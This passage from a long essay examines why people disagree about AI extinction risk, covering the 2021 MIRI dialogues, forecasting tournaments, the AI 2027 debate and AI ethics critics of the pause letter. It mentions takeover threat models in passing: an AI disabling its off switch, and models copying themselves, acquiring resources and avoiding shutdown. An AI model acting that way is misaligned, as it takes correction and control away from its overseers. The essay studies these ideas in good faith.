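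Human-sounding language made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, who is responsible for harm, or other topics. The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared it to nuclear weapons. Their opinions changed substantially, and they began to describe AI in more human terms. So readers responded much more to the content of a warning than to the choice of verbs, at least immediately afterwards. Hou and colleagues did not test whether the changes lasted, and they warn that human-sounding language might still affect people who encounter it every day.

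### Hearing the argument at all

Gabriel Alfour, who started a campaign at the advocacy group ControlAI, thinks this attention to framing is a mistake. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard that superintelligent AI might cause human extinction. Alfour says a campaign has to get people's attention, inform them, persuade them and get them to act, and that persuasion is "literally the easiest step" because people don't need much persuading to care about staying alive.

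ControlAI ignored experts who warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and advised it to stick to current issues. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour accuses the AI safety community of inventing sophisticated reasons to avoid saying plainly what it believes.

The campaign's results show that politicians will listen, but they are weaker evidence that persuasion is easy. A commenter counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112, with the rest in the House of Lords or the assemblies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The commenter looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. Another commenter said that signing a statement is different from passing a law that would stop companies from making a lot of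 money, and thought that the law would require lawmakers to accept the whole worldview behind it. Alfour replied that this was a safe thing to say, since the statements already exist and the laws do not, and asked the commenter to explain the difference more precisely.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* agrees with Alfour that awareness is the problem, but says that most of the people who shape AI policy don't believe the danger exists. People who have never heard of a danger need to be told about it, but those who have heard of it and don't believe in it need an argument. Machine-learning researchers include both kinds. Most of the people Gates interviewed had not heard of alignment, and about half of these accepted the basic argument once they heard it. But about 15 of the 40 who already knew of the field did not accept the argument, and neither did LeCun, who could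 state Russell's argument as well as Russell could.

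## Structured attempts to find where the disagreement lies

Most people in the surveys and reading studies spent about an hour or less on the arguments, so worried researchers could reasonably say that the sceptics had not had enough time. Since 2021, several groups have arranged longer exchanges between people who disagree about AI. The participants had agreed to spend the time, and some were paid.

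### Looking for a shared crux

*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught workshops on reasoning in the community around LessWrong. A statement is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. In double crux, two people who disagree look for a statement that one believes, the other denies, and both regard as a crux.

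Suppose two councillors disagree about a tram line. One supports it because she thinks drivers would switch to it, and the other opposes it because he thinks few would. If each would change sides on learning they were wrong about this, they can look at what drivers did in similar cities. This works only if both accept such comparisons as evidence. If one of them doesn't, their crux is what counts as evidence, and data from other cities won't settle it. In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien called the technique preliminary.

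Scientists have a more formal method, adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories design a study together, often with a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and they agree in advance which results should change their views. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34 per cent reported that beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider".

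Those figures are probably too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The scholars could also run experiments on the questions they disagreed about, such as whether eye movements help people remember words, whereas people arguing about whether AI will wipe out humanity cannot.

### The 2021 dialogues

In the autumn of 2021, MIRI set up a chat server where Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo could argue about how hard alignment is, with Soares as moderator. Ngo and Yudkowsky published the logs almost unedited, along with running summaries by Ngo and Soares. Christiano, Shah, Shulman, Karnofsky and others joined in later. The participants had thought about AI risk for years and already understood instrumental convergence.

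They got stuck on whether an AI that is very good at planning must also be dangerous. Shah summarised Yudkowsky's case in the Alignment Newsletter (2022). Yudkowsky expects people to keep improving AI until someone either destroys the world or uses a powerful system to prevent that. Such a system would have to produce plans that work in the real world, which means predicting consequences, noticing obstacles and searching for ways around them. He calls this kind of reasoning consequentialism, which here does not refer to the moral theory. He argues that developers get it by selecting systems that achieve impressive results, but that this does not determine which goals the planning will serve. Since survival and resources are useful for most goals, he expects disaster by default.

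Ngo suggested several ways around the problem. An AI might help with alignment research without making long-term plans about the world, or it might state a plan and leave people to decide whether to carry it out. Yudkowsky answered that the plan itself is the danger. If a powerful search has optimised a plan for the wrong target, and people don't understand the plan well enough to notice, they will cause the disaster by following it. He accepted that developers could in principle build planners with safer constraints, but he thought these planners would be worse at planning and that developers would probably build something else first.

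This resembled the argument over Karnofsky's tool AI nine years earlier, but Ngo and Yudkowsky spent longer on why they disagreed. Their second conversation began with Ngo's view that Yudkowsky was wrong about consequentialism and self-improving AI for related reasons. Ngo thought both were powerful abstractions that became messier when applied to real systems. He also wanted to know what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made in advance.

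Yudkowsky thought that people keep proposing an AI that does one thing but not another because they don't see what the two have in common. He believed that seeing it took a deep understanding of intelligence, which he found hard to convey. He told Ngo that understanding utility as he did would take exercises that he did not know how to set. Ngo's complaint was that his own views had not come across, because he had spent much of the debate questioning Yudkowsky's, so he wrote them up. He began by observing that researchers had met several of AI's grand challenges with systems that were far from general, such as Go programs that plan extremely well within the game but cannot plan anything else.

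Yudkowsky was therefore describing an inferential distance, while Ngo was describing a lack of evidence. Like Ellen, Yudkowsky said that the listener lacked a concept that took long study to acquire. He could be right, because experts often know things they can't put into words. But a listener can't tell such knowledge from a mistaken theory that its author finds compelling, so asking for predictions is a sensible way to check.

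*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the last of the dialogues, opens with summaries of the earlier debate and comments on them. Shah revised his own summary before publishing it in the newsletter. He could restate Yudkowsky's argument but remained more optimistic, so vocabulary was not the obstacle. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a reader's notes on the series, similarly describes the sticking point as a dispute over whether ideas such as consequentialism apply cleanly to the real world.

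Christiano and Yudkowsky tried harder to find a test of their disagreement. Christiano expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky did. According to MIRI's index, their conversation ended with near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence. The clearest difference they found was over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16 per cent.

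AI systems did so in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted both men's models of AI progress equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. That is a modest result after weeks of argument and almost four years of waiting. It also concerns the speed of progress, and is little evidence about whether good planners will pursue dangerous goals.

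### Who may speak in public

At the end of 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture started a similar project. It wanted leading people in the field to state their positions, find the cruxes of their disagreements and publish the discussions where possible. Conjecture argued that organisations could not coordinate on AI unless they knew what each other believed.

Conjecture's retrospective reported that people at AI companies expected their managers and communications teams to scrutinise whatever they said in public, an obstacle unrelated to understanding. One discussion with a DeepMind employee was still waiting for approval. Conjecture thought it was harmful for organisations to discourage staff from speaking openly. The employee replied that nothing in the retrospective was false but that readers might get a mistaken impression of DeepMind.

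Some critiques may go unanswered because a researcher who has read one and has a good answer decides that a public reply is not worth the trouble of getting it approved.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, used a forecasting tournament to try to find where people disagreed. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute says it paid participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The questions covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI.

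*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Neither side materially moved the other in four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, knowing that nobody would check their long-range forecasts for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how worried other participants were.

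Critics of the tournament blamed inferential distance, but disagreed about who was missing the concepts. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. A participant commenting on Astral Codex Ten complained that most of the worried people had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with critics such as Pope. The commenter added that the format was not designed for exploring particular disagreements in depth.

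### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded to these complaints by running a second study. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts from the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the worried participants.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which AI risk sceptics and people worried about the risk tried to find where they disagreed. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each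 other's views and suggest cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Worried | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |

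Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. So the exchange itself probably changed people's estimates even less than the table suggests.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups said the sceptics' case rested on the many steps between today's AI and extinction, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real examples, while the case for worry rested on fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on companies to be careless.

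A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out a worried participant's argument that survival, not extinction, was the outcome that needed many things to happen. This point greatly affects the estimated risk. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 30 per cent chance, the risk is about 0.2 per cent. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with a 90 per cent chance, the risk is about 41 per cent. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one worried participant making the argument, so the sceptics may have left it out because they seldom heard it.

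Some participants still thought that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to achieve.

### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether some event would happen by 2030. For the most promising, each person estimated how likely the event was and how much it would change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

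The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic and a worried participant, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reached that conclusion, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake's estimate would hardly move in either case.

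Blake put the chance of such a finding at 15 per cent and Yael at 31.5. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into an estimate of 22 per cent and calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 points.

Even that small gain depends on combining the two estimates. If Yael's 31.5 per cent is right, the average gap after 2030 will be 22.7 points, the same as it is now. This is not a fault in the question, because nobody can consistently expect future evidence to lower their estimate on average. If they did, they should lower it already. The sceptics had even less scope to expect a large change in their estimates. Someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1 per cent, since a tenth of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent.

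The break-in at Hugging Face has since made a positive answer more likely, though the question also requires that models can copy themselves and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic said they would move to 1 per cent if METR reached that conclusion, which is ten times their earlier estimate but still far below the worried group's.

Economic growth was another possible crux, but the participants did not agree on what rapid growth would mean for the risk of a catastrophe. The worried group gave a median chance of 43 per cent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 per cent. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight said it would make one less likely, because it would show that people could control such AI well enough to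 profit from it. Four said it would make no difference.

For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried participants would have become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would not have moved at all. One sceptic said that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they were not convincing now, there was little reason to follow them later. The sceptics would have moved if superforecasters as a group became more worried. Status therefore matters even among people who have spent weeks on the arguments, although it is not irrational to trust people whose reasoning you know.

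The two groups' views were closer on the distant future. Both thought AI would probably exceed human thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median estimates of 88 per cent for the worried group and 90 per cent for the sceptics. They also estimated the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

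| When a bad outcome happens | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 per cent | 20 per cent |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40 per cent | 30 per cent |

The figures are medians, so the rows need not add up. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Many sceptics expected AI to remain a tool for a long time. One of Field's two clusters of experts shares this view. Several sceptics objected to the label because they thought even a 1 per cent risk of extinction was far too high.

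### Checking the early forecasts

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the sceptical superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI. On questions about three language-model tests and the Mathematical Olympiad, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while the experts gave 24.6 per cent. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6 per cent.

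Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the experts were further off on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

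There was also no clear relationship between a person's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimate of the long-term risks, so a good record did not show whom to believe about 2100. Thirty-eight questions, few of them about AI, may be too few to reveal a weak relationship. The AI results favour the experts, but mainly on the speed of progress, and both sides in the later study expected very capable AI this century anyway.

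### *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Two widely read forecasts published in April 2025 disagreed in much the same way. *AI 2027* described AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

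In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini spent a two-day workshop trying to find strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what everyone agreed on, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. Clara Collier, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, edited the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

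They agreed on 11 points, including that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also wanted developers to be open about safety, independent auditors to check them, and governments to watch for companies improving AI rapidly in secret. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029.

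Most importantly, they agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, but not if strong AGI arrived within a decade. By strong AGI they meant AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply. This is a double crux, since the arrival of strong AGI would show Kapoor and Narayanan that their view had failed. But it is not much use as a test, because no one would know the answer until what they were arguing about had already happened.

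The two sides still disagreed about how strong AGI could come about. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that nobody could build it in a laboratory, because it would need feedback from real-world use, which would limit the pace of progress. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate dramatically once AI had automated AI research, and that methods of controlling AI without aligning it would fail as it became superhuman. It therefore treated alignment as far more urgent.

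One of the shared forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, has already proved wrong. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had mostly worked from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. Both sides were too cautious, so the result does not simply favour one of them. Because mathematics needs no laboratory, Kapoor and Narayanan can still argue that discoveries which depend on experiments will come more slowly, which is close to what they have said from the beginning.

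The evidence on AI research has shifted in both directions. When the *AI 2027* authors checked their scenario, they found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. A writer at Second Thoughts argued that it mattered more that, by their own estimate, AI had given AI research only 17 per cent of the boost they had expected by then. In the joint statement, the three authors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than when *AI 2027* came out. But in November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. If the speed-up continues, it will directly test Kapoor and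 Narayanan's claim about bottlenecks. They have said that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

According to a commenter under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had also said that he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now work on their own for hours, but he did not say how reliable an assistant would have to be, so two people could easily disagree about whether today's products should change his mind. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions had exact criteria for what would count as a yes.

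### Inferential distance or different priors

A person's prior is the probability they give to something before seeing the evidence. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors must end up with the same estimate if they know each other's current estimates and know each other to be rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is the doubtful one. If their priors differ, two people can understand each other perfectly, share all their evidence and still disagree.

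Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a worried person puts it at 25 per cent. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. If they update correctly, the sceptic goes to 1 per cent and the worried person to 77, so the gap between them triples even though both moved in the same direction. If the evidence is equally strong in the other direction, the sceptic falls to 0.01 per cent and the worried person to about 3, and the gap nearly disappears. This is why Blake and Yael would come closer together only if METR found nothing.

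The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. This difficulty sounds like inferential distance, but explanation may not be enough to remove it.

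The institute's study probably overstates how much of the wider disagreement comes from priors. Its sceptics had still put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in a tournament designed to let the other side persuade them, so people easily moved by a good explanation were less likely to be in the group. About half of the newcomers among the researchers Gates interviewed accepted the basic argument within an hour. Inferential distance may therefore explain much of the disagreement among people who have never heard the case, but little of what remains after 80 hours.

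Yudkowsky would presumably say that 80 hours is not enough either. These studies don't rule that out, but it becomes harder to believe as the hours add up, and Ngo, Shah and Christiano had spent years on the subject. Motives might also explain the disagreement. One reader of the 2021 dialogues suspected that people whose jobs and funding depended on alignment being manageable could not fully take in the argument that it wasn't. A commenter on the institute's summary suspected the worried side instead, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history. Both suspicions are plausible, but neither helps decide who is correct.

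People can still argue productively about priors, such as whether the arrival of AI is more like the arrival of electricity or the arrival of humans. The institute also found that worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. One commenter thought this might reflect the positions they had to defend, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign when an argument fails to persuade a group of proven forecasters.

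A third asked whether the worried participants trusted such arguments in general or only when the subject was AI. Researchers could find out by giving both groups multi-step arguments about questions in other fields whose answers will be known within a year or two. If the people who trusted those arguments also made better forecasts, the sceptics would have a reason to reconsider that did not depend on anyone's opinion about AI. The institute has said it would like to study whether people who trust such arguments also forecast more accurately.

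## AI ethics critics who reject the framing

The sceptics in the forecasting studies thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely, but they were willing to spend weeks arguing about the odds. Many researchers in AI ethics think this is the wrong thing to argue about. They study the harm AI systems do now, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, intrusive surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of the best-known researchers in the field understand the alignment argument, and one of their allies used to believe it. These critics object that the argument draws attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, suits the companies building AI, and rests on an ideology most people would reject.

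### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 conference on AI risk, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In it, the institute asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

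The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, did not welcome the citation and replied within days through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, which they had proposed themselves. They also agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these points.

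They said the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, including companies exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, a flood of synthetic media, and a growing concentration of power. They blamed this omission on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of ChatGPT as a mind may trust it too readily and may blame the software for harm its makers caused. Hou and colleagues later found that human-sounding language made little immediate difference to people's views on responsibility, so the worry about blame may be exaggerated.

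Gebru and her co-authors argued that companies choose to build ever larger systems for profit and that regulation can change those choices. They rejected the idea that society can decide only how fast to run the race. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists, and workers traumatized by filtering the systems' output.

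The Future of Life Institute published its answers the same day, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers were deeply concerning, that it had supported European AI legislation, and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". This was a good answer to anyone who thought the institute did not care about present harms, but it did less to address the complaint that the letter had started a public conversation about something else.

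Not all signatories of the 2023 "pause letter" were longtermists. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment, most of which resemble the critics' own concerns.

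The sample is small and about three-quarters of the emails led to no interview, but the interviews support both sides. Gebru and her co-authors were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed, and some of those professionals shared their concerns. On the other hand, the letter became famous because experts signed it, and the public could easily have concluded that they all feared extinction.

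### Do extinction stories distract people?

Others soon made the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute had consulted on the letter, answered this complaint in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. People had asked him to stop discussing catastrophic risks because the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". He replied that nobody tells campaigners to stop discussing climate change because it takes attention away from child labour. He would have understood the request if his critics had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but he had not heard one.

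Bengio's comparison with climate change and child labour is not quite fair to the critics. Those two causes have separate campaigns and separate laws, while both groups of AI researchers want space in the same news stories and clauses in the same bills. We would need evidence to know whether one group crowds out the other.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the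 *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Because that question mixed up probability and severity, participants in the second experiment separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Those in the third answered all three questions. Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

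| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the February result clearly survived Hoes and Gilardi's correction for running many tests, and it points away from distraction. The one sign of distraction, the −0.42, narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger experiment three weeks later did not reproduce it. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated AI as more capable of causing them.

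The experiments are good evidence that a few extinction stories do not make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs. They provide little evidence about the effects on money and political attention, which probably matter more to the critics. Survey respondents can rate both problems as very serious, but newspapers have limited space and foundations have limited budgets. A study of news coverage, grants or legislation before and after the spring of 2023 would test more directly whether warnings about extinction divert money and attention from other problems.

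The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result but complained about Hoes's announcement of it, which contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". The post called the phrase "beyond obnoxious" but added that it made the finding more credible, since any bias she had would have favored the opposite result.

### When motives matter

Mitchell raised a different objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July, so there was some reason to wonder about motives.

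An arguer's motives matter to the extent that the audience has to take claims on trust. In Russell's example, a coffee-fetching robot gains 0.18 by disabling its off switch, and the result is the same even if a paid lobbyist does the calculation. To show that the argument fails, a critic has to find a faulty premise or step.

How much testimony should count depends partly on the interests of whoever gives it. Suppose a company reports that its unreleased model could be very dangerous, nobody outside can examine the model, and a listener starts out thinking the danger is 10 per cent likely to be real. If the company profits from seeming powerful, and would issue the warning 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't, the warning raises the probability only to about 14 per cent. If a disinterested inspector would give the same warning 60 per cent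 of the time when the danger is real and 5 per cent of the time when it isn't, the probability rises to about 57 per cent. Discounting the company's word is therefore reasonable, provided the listener also discounts reassurance from companies that profit from seeming safe.

Motives also matter when people decide who should write the rules or receive public money. An official choosing members for an advisory panel should know who pays the candidates, even if every candidate's arguments are good. Most of what Gebru and Mitchell said about interests concerned similar questions about who sets priorities for AI and who gains from them, and it is not evidence about whether a superhuman AI would be controllable.

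Bengio used the same kind of argument against his opponents, writing that people who resist regulation often have a financial or personal interest in speeding up AI. Such interests are a good reason to be wary of their lobbying, but a weak reason to dismiss their claims about AI's benefits.

A claim about interests can also be wrong. Vague talk of godlike future machines may well help a company attract investors, but pausing the training of its best models would cost it a great deal, so it is harder to see the pause itself as a favour to the industry. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anyone close to building AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in the way.

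### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a paper summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They traced the widespread view of AGI as an obvious goal to a cluster of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanism seeks to enhance human beings radically through technology, and extropianism and cosmism extend this to new kinds of minds spread through space. Singularitarianism expects a rapid leap to superhuman intelligence. The other movements are rationalism, which centres on LessWrong, effective altruism and longtermism.

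Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to early twentieth-century eugenics. In a discussion transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that some eugenicists moved from wanting to breed better humans to wanting to transcend humanity. Gebru and Torres think that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harming marginalised people.

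Unfamiliar concepts cannot explain this disagreement. Gebru recalled hearing the case for AI risk more than a decade earlier, from someone who had been to an effective altruism conference. As she retold it, even a minuscule chance of extinction outweighs everything else because so many people might live in the future. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had both rejected this weak version by 2012, and the principle of charity would require her to answer a stronger one. But Torres had been a longtermist for many years and knew the stronger versions.

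Ozy Brennan, who writes sympathetically about effective altruism, accepted part of the criticism in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections is the first thing a medieval peasant would notice. The label can help outsiders see such assumptions. But Brennan objected that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

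Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either of them thinks about future generations.

Arithmetic mostly supports this. With eight billion people alive, a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and even the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent means about 30 million. Nobody needs longtermism to care about deaths on that scale. At one chance in a billion, the expected toll is eight people, and only the trillions who might live later could make the risk a priority. The ideology therefore matters a great deal only if the probability is tiny. But Gebru and Torres could reply that a person's ideology affects which probabilities seem plausible, and nobody can reliably measure them.

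The history is a limited objection because an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson, for whom the standard measure of correlation is named, was a committed eugenicist, and researchers now use his statistic to detect racial bias in algorithms. Origins matter more for values, though, and Gebru and Torres mainly attack the vision of a good future behind AGI. Anyone asked to accept that vision can reasonably want to know which people its earlier supporters meant to exclude.

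### Why another explanation would not help

Ellen's readers did not know what he meant by "needs", and a patient paraphrase cleared up the confusion. Gebru would probably gain little from a clearer account of instrumental convergence, because she is asking who should decide what counts as urgent and why she should trust them. She told the Truthdig audience that effective altruists had moved from the fringe of her field to the centre of its funding, and that she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. She may see a careful introduction to alignment written by those same people as more of the same problem.

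*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the dispute over the letter as the start of an identity-based conflict between people worried about AI's present effects and people worried about future ones. Once people argue as members of a camp, they may see conceding a point as a defeat. Actions are more likely than explanations to build trust here. Alignment researchers could campaign for the disclosure and liability rules that Gebru and her co-authors requested without compromising their own goals. The critics could say what evidence about an AI system would make them worry about losing control of it.

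### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Safety here means roughly technical alignment and robustness research.

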